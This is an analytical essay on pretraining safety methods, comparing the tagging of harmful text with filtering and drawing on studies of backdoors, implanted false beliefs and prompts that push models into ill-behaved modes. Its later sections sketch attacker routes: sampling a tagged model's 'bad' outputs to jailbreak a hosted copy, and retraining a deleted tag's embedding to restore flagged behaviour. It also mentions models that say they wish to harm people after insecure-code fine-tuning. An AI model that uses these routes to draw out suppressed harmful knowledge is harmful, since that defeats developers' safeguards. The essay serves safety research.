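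A model that started earlier also read more rephrased text and more refusals. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of such text. That rules out the simple explanation that more safety text always makes a model safer, but the results could still reflect a best amount of safety text rather than a best time to introduce it.

Another gap is that every model that switched kept the interventions until the end of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that the last text a model reads can affect how well its refusals survive later training. The study split one partly trained model into six copies and gave each a different final 500 million tokens. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After identical fine-tuning, the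 two refused about equally often. Both then went through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. The smaller drop appeared only when the safety text came last. The experiment used no warning tags, and the effect nearly disappeared when the final stretch was a very small share of all training. Still, it suggests that some of the benefit Sam and colleagues found may come from what their models read last, regardless of when the interventions began.

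### What the probes and trivia scores measure

Sam and colleagues also compared the models' activations. They fitted linear probes, which classify a text by a weighted sum of the activations, on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe text above a random safe one. The probes did best on models trained with tags from the start. Starting early without tags helped only slightly.

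This result doesn't show that tagged models understand harm better, because the tags make it partly automatic. A language model computes the score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of its final-layer activations. If it predicts the warning token well, some weighted sum of those activations already separates flagged text from the rest, and a linear probe on the final layer can find it. The probe's labels came from the same scoring scheme that the tagging classifiers were built to reproduce. So the probes mostly confirm that the model learned the tag, and they don't test how much it knows about weapons, fraud or anything else in the flagged text.

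A clean internal separation between harmful and harmless requests does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three open models fine-tuned on 300 harmful requests and answers complied with the great majority of harmful requests, even though probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97.

The timing study's closest thing to a knowledge test was TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without worked examples. The model with interventions from the start of pretraining got 12.7% right, compared with 10.0% when interventions began 20% of the way through, 5.8% when they began 60% of the way through, and 6.0% for the filtered model. At first sight, these scores suggest that filtering roughly halved the model's general knowledge.

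However, the models with interventions also trained on rewritten versions of the unsafe documents, which kept many of their facts, while the filtered model trained on neither version. Sam and colleagues attribute the better scores to high-quality synthetic text. Much of that text was written as questions and answers, which may have taught the models to respond to a bare question. So the gap can't be credited to the tags or to contact with bad text. It also didn't appear in the earlier study by Maini and colleagues, where the model trained on raw text scored 35.2% on TriviaQA, the model trained on the safest text 34.6%, and the model with all the rewritten data 33.3%.

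### Does a model that never meets bad text behave worse?

The filtered models did badly in both studies. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text, attack success rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns fails to learn how to respond to them.

Li and colleagues, who added 4chan posts to a clean corpus, give the most detailed argument for why this might happen. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so several features end up sharing similar directions in its internal space. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

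$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length one that points in the feature's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. They expected a feature that is rare in the training data to be more entangled. If toxicity is rare, then pushing a model's activations away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated things. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, entanglement of the rare features did fall as their share of the data grew.

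They then tested this on models with about a billion parameters. Steering means shifting the activity of 30 of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, away from the toxic direction. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means more damage to general ability.

| Model | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
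|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean corpus, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Written toxicity labels in the corpus | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |

The fair comparison is between models with about the same loss. At losses of 2.85 and 2.88, the 4chan model is far less toxic than the clean one on Toxigen but marginally more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The last row shows an earlier tagging method, which puts a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before each text. It did well on Toxigen but made almost no difference on Real Toxicity Prompts.

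Preference training also worked better on the model with 4chan data, which scored 27.45 on Toxigen afterwards, compared with 38.86 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced only a small difference in the same direction. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that. The comparison is imperfect because the 4chan models trained on more text in total.

Some evidence favors filtering. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token-level filtering learned to refuse well. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering reduced unsafe images with no systematic loss of quality. But even the models trained on no unsafe images produced some, and fine-tuning on safe images raised the rate of unsafe images for all of them.

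Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering makes a model less likely to produce abuse on its own. But to refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful, and examples of harmful text may help with that. The five-point rise that Maini and colleagues found is also a small effect to base a general claim on, especially since the later fine-tuning could have interacted with many other differences between the two corpora.

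Attack success is also a poor measure of what a model knows. The judge that Maini and colleagues used checks whether a reply is a clear and substantial instance of the harmful behaviour, not whether the instructions would work. A filtered model with 1.7 billion parameters could therefore comply more often than an unfiltered one while knowing less about how to do what it was asked.

Li, Tang and colleagues ran an experiment in which behaviour and knowledge are easier to tell apart. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects and trained models with 135 million parameters on text about it. In this world it is fine to write that drug B leads to heart failure, since a patient may need to know, but harmful to name drug B as a way to cause heart failure. They filtered all the harmful sentences out of one model's corpus. After fine-tuning, that model refused direct requests, but when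 an attacker wrote the opening of its reply, it named a suitable drug 30.6% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning the figure was 43.2%. The model had apparently worked backwards from the permitted sentences.

A stricter filter that removed every mention of a bad effect brought both figures close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Another model was trained on the same text as the first filtered model, with a safety verdict added after each segment. Its figures were 7.6% and 2.2%, and its accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. It was trained on the same sentences about drug B and heart failure as the model that gave the answer away 43.2% of the time, so the verdicts most likely changed what it would write without removing the facts it had learned.

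## How tagged text changes what the model knows without the tag

In the drug experiment, safety verdicts kept a model from misusing facts it had learned from permitted text. Tags may not keep a model from using what it learned from flagged text when the tag is absent, though developers may hope for this further protection. A tag is part of the model's input, and the model uses the same weights for every input. When the training program processes a document that begins with "bad", it adjusts the weights that the model will later use after "good" or with no tag.

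This can be made exact for a single small training step. Let *d* be a tagged document, *q* an untagged question with its correct answer, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training on *d* changes the loss on *q* by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(d)$$

where ∇L is the gradient. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the tagged document makes the model better at the untagged question. The tag seals off its text only if the sum is zero, and this has to be true for every question the developers care about, over the whole of training. Nothing in the ordinary loss pushes towards that.

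### A toy model with two weights

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. It judges a single statement, "drug B causes heart failure", and gives it the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w + uz)}}$$

The sum *w* + *uz* is called the logit. The input *z* is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it isn't, so *w* affects the logit in every context and *u* affects it only when the tag is present. Both *w* and *u* start at zero, so the initial probability is 0.5.

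Suppose we train the model only on tagged documents that assert the fact. The loss is −log *p*, and its gradient is −(1 − *p*) with respect to both *w* and *u*, so every step raises the two weights by the same amount. When the logit under the tag reaches 4, each weight is 2. The model then assigns the fact a probability of 0.98 with the tag and 0.88 without it, even though no untagged training document mentioned the fact.

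Other training conditions split the logit differently. Each row of the table stops when the logit under the tag reaches 4.

| Training condition | *w* | Added by the tag | Probability with the tag | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged statements only | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| The same, with a tag input of 2 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Tagged statements, with a heavy penalty on *w* | about 0 | about 4 | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
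| Tagged statements, and equally many untagged denials | −3.6 | 7.6 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it doesn't help here. It applies to both weights equally, so when they must add up to 4, the penalty is smallest with each at 2. The penalty in the third row must apply to *w* alone, which requires knowing which weights are shared, and in a real network nobody knows this in advance.

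Untagged denials separate the two contexts most sharply. But no amount of untagged text that never mentions drug B contributes to the gradient of *w*, so the probability stays at 0.88.

Tags should probably separate styles much better than facts. Untagged text is full of civil sentences, which are evidence that insults are not the default way to write, but it contains very little evidence that a particular laboratory procedure doesn't work. Korbak and colleagues got their best results on toxicity, which is a matter of style.

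The toy model could easily be too pessimistic, because its tag only adds to the logit. A real network can learn to use the tag as a multiplier, and so switch a piece of knowledge on or off almost completely. Experiments are needed to measure how much real networks do this.

### Facts learned in one context and used in another

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can use a fact in prompts that look nothing like the documents that state it. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them, such as that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. They then gave the model an English question and the name Pangolin and checked whether it answered in German. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers.

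After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, up from 2% before. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. After fine-tuning on 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded 17% of the time. A real corpus is closer to the paraphrases, because many authors describe the same fact in their own words.

The 17% score is still low, but it measures how often the model acted on the description, which was much harder than recalling it. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task in response to prompts they had not seen in training. A model could therefore recall a fact almost perfectly and still rarely act on it.

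Such dormant facts can also affect a model's behaviour in later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a review in German earned 10 more, though the prompt didn't mention the German bonus. A model fine-tuned on the descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. A control model, with the same fine-tuning except for those descriptions, never answered in German, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95.

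Sometimes no single document states the fact, and the model has to combine several. Berglund and colleagues tested this with one document saying which company made a chatbot and another saying what the chatbot did, and the best score they saw was 9%. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, got more striking results with heavier training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances. The model could afterwards say which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, scoring well above a baseline that corrected for lucky guesses. It essentially failed when they instead put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing, which suggests that the inference happened during training.

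Treutlein and colleagues present this as a problem for censoring a corpus, since hints may remain after every explicit statement is removed. Their data was unusually dense, with 5,045 training examples for each hidden city, whereas hints in web text would be thinly scattered. They also report that the ability is unreliable, particularly in smaller models. A tagged corpus, however, contains the explicit statements as well as the hints, so the model has less to infer.

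One proposed mechanism closely resembles *w*. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reproduced several of these effects by training a single vector and adding it to the model's internal activations at one layer. The paper tentatively hypothesizes that ordinary fine-tuning finds a similar vector, which moves the activations towards a general concept the model already has. In some tasks the vector applied only to the codename's tokens, so the shift can be local. But once the model links a codename to the general concept of Paris, it also links the codename to everything it knows about Paris.

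### Tags that change how much a model absorbs

Those experiments used untagged text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tagged the text and found that a tag can change how much a model learns from the text that follows it.

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. The data included definitions of the aliases, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is the alias. One tag came before definitions that always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and another came before definitions that never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which one marked reliable definitions only from the data.

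In a second stage, the researchers added definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, without any questions and answers. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

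Krasheninnikov and colleagues favour an explanation based on the dot product between gradients. Before the second stage began, they compared the gradients that new definitions would produce with the gradients of the matching questions. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. The toy model leaves this out. A tag changes the activations inside the network, so it can also change the direction in which the tagged text moves the shared weights. The researchers don't claim to know why training produces this alignment.

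The model still learned from text under the unreliable tag. In the first stage, its answers were slightly worse for aliases with false definitions than for aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the false text even though this hurt its predictions. On direct questions about whom an alias stood for, definitions under a new, third tag led to better answers than definitions under the reliable tag. The team could not explain this result, which disappeared when they trained on all the data in one stage.

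How much the model relied on a tag also depended on how often the tag was right. The model ignored tags that were right half the time. When tags were right 95% of the time, it relied on them more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar preference with named sources. Their data described 60 fictitious chatbots, and "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" gave conflicting accounts of each. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions without a source, which showed which outlet was usually right. When asked about the other 20, the model gave the TechNews account for 92% of them if TechNews had been right 75% of the time, and for all of them if it had been right 90% of the time. Because the model was choosing between two accounts, this test doesn't show that it would ignore an unreliable source that nobody contradicted.

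A bigger obstacle to using this effect on flagged text is that such text can be accurate. These models discounted tagged statements because the statements were false, and so didn't help to predict anything else. Text about dangerous biology is mostly true and agrees with textbooks and journal articles elsewhere in the corpus, so a model that learns it will predict those better. A "bad" tag on accurate text should therefore behave more like the reliable tag in these experiments than the unreliable one, whatever its developers mean by it.

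### Source tags and the storage of facts

Tags can also affect how efficiently a model stores facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which let them calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the tokens described people they would later test the model on, and each of those facts appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model learned almost nothing about the people in the junk biographies, but the junk cut its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with one special token, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. More training had a similar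 effect.

| Times each useful fact appeared | Capacity lost to junk, no tag | Capacity lost to junk, useful text tagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

The losses are measured against a model that saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no damage, even without a tag.

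Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn on its own which labels mark text worth learning. This is good evidence that tags change what the shared weights store. But they tagged the text they wanted the model to learn, and their junk text was random, so the model had little to learn from it. In a flagged corpus, the tag instead goes on the unwanted documents, which repeat the same facts in many forms and are quite learnable.

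Two studies on real web text suggest that coarse labels help learning much less than detailed ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models trained with the full web address before each document needed 60 billion tokens to match standard models trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels gave no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores did speed up learning. A two-valued "good" or "bad" token is about as coarse as a label can be, though one token was enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose token separated useful text from junk perfectly.

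Some of what a model learns from tagged text becomes tied to the tag, which is why Gao and colleagues ended training with plain documents. That short final phase restored the scores, so the separation didn't last long once the model trained on untagged text where the same knowledge was useful.

### Labelling text as false

A developer could make the tag much more explicit by telling the model that the text is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike a developer who tags flagged text, they wanted to implant false facts. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They counted the model as believing a claim if it used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged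 and represented it internally much as it represented true statements.

In one version, every synthetic document began with a notice that it was written to make language models believe something false. Another added a list of exactly which parts were false, and a third attributed the document to a country called "Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened the model's belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers put one of the documents in the prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer.

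The exception for gravity roughly fits the toy model. Llama's pretraining data contained a lot of untagged text that contradicts an inverse cube law of gravity, but relatively little about the exact chemistry of Roman concrete, the subject of one of the plausible falsehoods.

Slocum and colleagues also tested a neutral tag, in what is probably the closest test of tagging as developers would use it. Models fine-tuned on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. To stop this, they put the prefix "DOCTAG" before each synthetic document, left the prefix out of the loss, and left the web pages untagged. The models then mentioned the claim much less often, and they could almost never identify it when asked what false information they had recently trained on. But they still believed the claim about as firmly as models trained without the prefix.

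The tag changed when the model raised the subject but mostly did not change its answers about it. The web pages can explain both results. They were full of text that doesn't suddenly turn to cake temperatures, which taught the model not to do that without the tag. But few of them would have given the right temperature, so they did little to correct its answers. The details of the tag mattered somewhat, since belief in the wrong temperature fell on some tests when the researchers trained the model to predict the prefix as well as read it.

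One label did keep the model from believing false claims. The researchers rewrote the data as conversations, each starting with an instruction that said the claims were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer held the false beliefs. The same instruction worked only partly on documents. The researchers suggest that the updates went into a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary way of answering alone. Llama had already learned to behave very differently when asked to pretend, which in the toy model would be like starting with a strong tag input. A model has no such earlier training to draw on when a new control token is introduced at the start of pretraining. Inoculation prompting is based on a similar idea, since it also relies on an instruction to account for unwanted training data.

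Enkhbayar (2025) reports in *Learning from Negative Examples* that warnings largely failed to stop a model from learning to write insecure code. He fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on code with security holes, then asked it for ordinary functions such as database queries. Without fine-tuning, 16.7% of its answers had security holes. This rose to 83.3% after training on insecure code without warnings, and to 76.7% after training on the same kind of code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Training on prose that described the security holes, with no code, gave 33.3%.

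The warned model also wrote the warning in every answer. It had learned the label and the bad code as one pattern and produced both without a prompt for either. Korbak and colleagues blocked the "bad" token for this reason, but Enkhbayar took no equivalent step. His paper is a single-author preprint, and its rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per model. With samples that small, finding no significant difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is weak evidence that the two rates are equal. The gap between 76.7% and 16.7% is much less likely to be due to chance.

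### How far a tag can reduce transfer

The results so far range from almost no reduction with "DOCTAG" to apparently complete protection with an instruction to pretend. Tags seem to work best when the untagged text shows the model what to do instead. Backdoors, in which an attacker plants text in a corpus so that a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour, are an extreme case because nearly the whole corpus shows normal behaviour without the trigger. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combined many pretraining experiments in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, reports that a poisoned model behaves much like a clean one when the trigger is absent.

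For facts, developers would have to write the missing contradictions themselves, as untagged text that denies true statements about, say, pathogens. Slocum and colleagues used essentially this technique to implant false beliefs. It might work, but the model would then give wrong answers to legitimate questions on the same subject, and it could still know without the tag any fact the developers forgot to deny.

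Even a complete success would show only that the model doesn't use the fact without the tag in the situations tested. The pretending model no longer believed the false facts in its ordinary answers, but it may still have a record of them, which Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief weren't designed to find. In the last row of the toy model, the probability of the fact without the tag is 0.03, far lower than in any other row. Training had to make the tag's weight almost four times as large as in the first row, because the tag now has to overcome the denials as well as produce the fact. A model like this has learned both the fact and its denial, along with a rule for choosing between them, so it doesn't know less about drug B. Anyone who can supply the tag, or text that has the same effect on the network, can bring the probability of the fact back to 0.98.

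## A tagged model holds every distribution it was trained on

Ordinary text can have the same effect as a tag. When the model learned what follows the tag "bad", it also learned what documents with that tag look like, so an untagged prompt that resembles them is evidence for the tag.

### One distribution for each tag

The earlier example has a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, with 20,000 in the target domain, and a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose the developers put one tag at the start of each document, which is simpler than tagging every sentence, except for a random 1% of documents that they leave untagged. Let $p_-$ be the distribution of text in the target domain and $p_+$ the distribution of all other text.

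| Label | Documents | In the target domain | What an ideal model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 970,200 | 0 | $p_+$ |
| "bad" | 19,800 | 19,800 | $p_-$ |
| none | 10,000 | about 200 | 2% $p_-$ and 98% $p_+$ |

For the documents under a label *c*, the average loss is

$$H(p_c) + D_{KL}\big(p_c \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

where $p_c$ is the true distribution of those documents and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ is the model's distribution after that label. The first term, the entropy, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions match. Training minimizes the sum of these losses, each weighted by its label's share of the corpus.

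Training pushes the model to predict target text after "bad" as accurately as it predicts everything else after "good", so the weights end up holding the unwanted distribution, and one token selects it. The "bad" term has a weight of only 2%, so a small model may fit it less well, but a developer can't rely on that.

### A prompt as evidence about the label

Without a tag, the ideal model predicts a mixture:

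$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_-(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_+(x)$$

Here α is the share of target text, 0.02. It is also the prior probability that a document belongs to the target domain, before the model has read any of it. If the model also learned to predict the tags, the prior is visible in its output at the start of a document, where the model gives "bad" a probability of 1.98% and "good" 97.02%.

Now suppose the model reads a prompt *s*. Let *r* be the ratio $p_-(s)/p_+(s)$, which is how many times likelier the prompt is in target text than elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives

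$$P(\text{target} \mid s) = \frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r + 1 - \alpha}$$

For *r* = 100 this is 2/2.98, or about 67%. If every sentence of the prompt is ten times more likely in target text, given the sentences before it, the probability rises quickly with each sentence.

| Sentences in the prompt | *r* | Probability of the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 2 | 100 | 67% |
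| 3 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.5% |

The continuation *y* then follows a mixture with the new weights:

$$p(y \mid s) = P(\text{target} \mid s)\, p_-(y \mid s) + \big(1 - P(\text{target} \mid s)\big)\, p_+(y \mid s)$$

Two hostile sentences from a forum argument could easily be a hundred times likelier in abusive documents than in the rest of the corpus. With a prior of 2%, about two thirds of the model's continuations after those sentences would be target text, even with no tag anywhere. A prior of 2% therefore gives little protection.

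The same effect is a problem for researchers who use language models to simulate people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Intervention*, 2026) warn that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment can also change who the simulated people are. For example, a high price in the prompt might make the model simulate richer customers, so the high-price and low-price groups would no longer be comparable. They trace this to training on observational data, where the text of a prompt correlates with hidden facts about the writer.

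### What forcing "good" changes

With perfect flags, no target document carries the "good" tag, so α is zero after "good" and the formula gives zero for every value of *r*. Given that tag, an ideal model would continue even a very hostile prompt as an unflagged document containing those words would, such as a moderation guide or a news report that quotes the abuse and then describes the court case.

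Real models fall short of this. One reason is that a prompt made entirely of flagged text never follows "good" in the training data. Both $p_+(s)$ and α are then zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The network still produces an output, but nothing in training determined how much weight the tag should have relative to the prompt. This is probably why the "good" token failed on a row of email addresses in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues.

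Their sampling procedure could also let bad text into the samples they drew without a prompt. For toxicity and personal data, only the first sentence of each sample had a tag. The untagged sentences in training were a random 1% of all sentences, both good and bad, so an ideal model would treat each later sentence as drawn from that mixture, with only the earlier text to indicate whether it should be good or bad. With adversarial prompts, they blocked only the "bad" tag, so the model could still write "good" before a new sentence of its reply.

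Also, a network never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, and a real classifier lets some target documents through under "good". The prior after "good" is thus small but positive. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how much protection a small prior gives. They write a model as the same two-part mixture, with a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and prove that some prompt of about

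$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved component. β is the minimum average evidence per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and ε is how close to the bad component's average behaviour the attacker wants to get.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it helps slowly. If sentences favour the target domain ten to one, β is 2.3. With ε at 0.1, an attacker needs 3.3 sentences when the prior is 2% and 7.6 when it is one in a million, so making the unwanted component 20,000 times rarer adds about four sentences. Wolf and colleagues also prove that starting the input with a well-behaved text, such as a company's instructions, only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of that text.

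They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract the ill-behaved component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. The original model began behaving badly after around three sentences of this text, close to their estimate. A standard well-behaved opening delayed this by about one sentence.

With a tagged model, an attacker could skip the fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of the weights could prompt the model with the "bad" token, collect samples, and use them as prompts against a hosted version where the company blocks the token.

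The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable at any length, and these assumptions may not hold. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, though the experiment suggests that such prompts aren't hard to find.

### Language models as simulators

A web corpus has millions of authors, so a mixture of two components is a great simplification. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes models straight out of pretraining as mixtures over the hundreds of millions of people who wrote their text. The simulator view, which dates from about 2022, goes further. In this view, a model trained to predict text learns to imitate the processes that produced the text, and the model is distinct from the characters in its output. The model is like a law of physics, and the prompt is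 like the starting conditions. The same model can write a swindler's emails and the victim's replies without having the swindler's aims.

On this view, a control token is one more starting condition. The "bad" token makes certain authors more likely, and an abusive prompt does the same less directly.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) built a safety plan on this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the camera stands for the whole procedure that collects text from the world. Given a prompt, the model infers which hidden states of the world most likely led to that text, then predicts what the camera would record next. Their plan is to choose prompts whose most likely explanation is a capable, well-meaning human author. They worry especially about prompts that make the model predict the output of another AI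 system, which might be dangerous.

A user can condition a tagged model only on text. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote an introduction claiming a full solution. The added text made a claim of success more likely without making the solution more likely to be correct.

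They suggest training on text marked with its date and web address, so that a user can specify a source more firmly than by mentioning it in a sentence. Ideally the marker would appear at random points in each document, so that developers could insert it after any passage and see the model's estimate of where the passage came from. The warning tokens of Maini and colleagues give a similar estimate of how harmful a passage is.

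Metadata is still only text that the model observes, and it could be false. Hubinger and colleagues recommend never mislabelling anything in training and making this as obvious to the model as possible. They think false labels are harmless at deployment if the model never saw any in training. A "good" token in front of an abusive prompt is a false label, so how strongly it affects the output should depend on how reliable the tags were during training.

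They also report a sign that models don't simply accept a text's description of itself. An OpenAI model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100.

Filtering fits the same framework, because deleting documents builds the condition into the corpus instead of stating it in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues add that this works only if the model doesn't start predicting the filtering process itself.

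### How far real models depart from the formula

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, extends the simulator view to chat assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, fine-tuning is evidence about which character to play, as a prompt is. Training an assistant to write insecure code that nobody asked for would make a malicious character more likely, which would explain why such models also express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues cite research that found the same internal directions for traits such as "evil" underlying changes caused by prompts and by training, which supports treating the two alike.

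Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Automated searches find meaningless strings that make models comply with harmful requests. They doubt that a model takes such a string as evidence about the assistant's character, and think the string exploits something like a bug. The mixture formula doesn't account for these strings either. A meaningless string is about as unlikely in target text as elsewhere, so *r* is near 1 and the formula predicts no effect, but the string could still push a tagged model away from "good".

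*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that the word "simulation" suggests a single simulated reality inside the model, and that it is better to ask directly what the model would predict for the next token. It doesn't claim that these arguments are decisive. They don't affect the results above, because the mixture formula concerns only predictions and doesn't require the network to contain characters.

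A more serious problem is that a trained model may not reproduce the distributions that its prompts describe. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-32B, answer a 44-question personality test as each of 1,144 personas. The answers of 2,058 real people spread out smoothly, while the model's answers fell into separate clusters. A tag could similarly produce a caricature of flagged text, with less variety than the original. The "bad" samples would then be a poor measure of what the weights contain.

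Fine-tuning can also change which distributions a user can reach. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the model before its training on human feedback. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer, which lowers α, and also easier to distinguish, which raises β. The two components become equally likely at a length of roughly log(1/α)/β, so lowering α increases that length and raising β reduces it. If α falls from 2% to 0.002% and β rises from 2.3 to 11.5, for example, the length shrinks from 1.7 sentences to 0.9. Tagging might also raise β, because it trains the network to separate flagged from unflagged text, but Korbak and colleagues didn't measure this.

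Chat fine-tuning data normally contains no "bad" tokens, so it doesn't directly train the model on what to write after one. It may still change how the model responds to the token, because the weights are shared. If a fine-tuned model starts to refuse under "bad", the token no longer elicits the flagged distribution, but the model may still have the knowledge. The models of Maini and colleagues became less safe again after further training on school mathematics, so the suppressed behaviour was evidently still available.

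### Deleting the tag after training

A developer might train with both tags and then delete "bad" from the vocabulary before release. This removes the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, so users can no longer enter the token and the model can no longer produce it.

For any input that doesn't contain "bad", the effect on the next token *y* is easy to calculate:

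$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{1 - p_{\text{old}}(\text{bad})}$$

The other tokens share the probability that "bad" had, in proportion to their own probabilities, and nothing else changes. At the start of a document in the running example, every other token becomes about 2% more likely. Blocking the token during sampling, as Korbak and colleagues did, gives the same result.

Deleting a tag's embedding removes only 768 of the 124 million weights in the GPT-2 architecture that Korbak and colleagues used. The weights trained to produce flagged text in response to that embedding stay in place, as do the weights that apply without any tag (*w* in the toy model of the previous section). The prompt that raised the probability of the target domain to 67% contained no tag, so it works as well after the deletion as before.

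Someone with a copy of the weights could probably also replace the token by adding a new vocabulary item and training only its 768 numbers on a sample of target text, with every other weight frozen. That should take much less text than teaching the subject from the beginning, because the network can already produce such text and the new embedding only has to trigger it. A perfectly filtered model would lack that ability, so the new embedding would have nothing to trigger.

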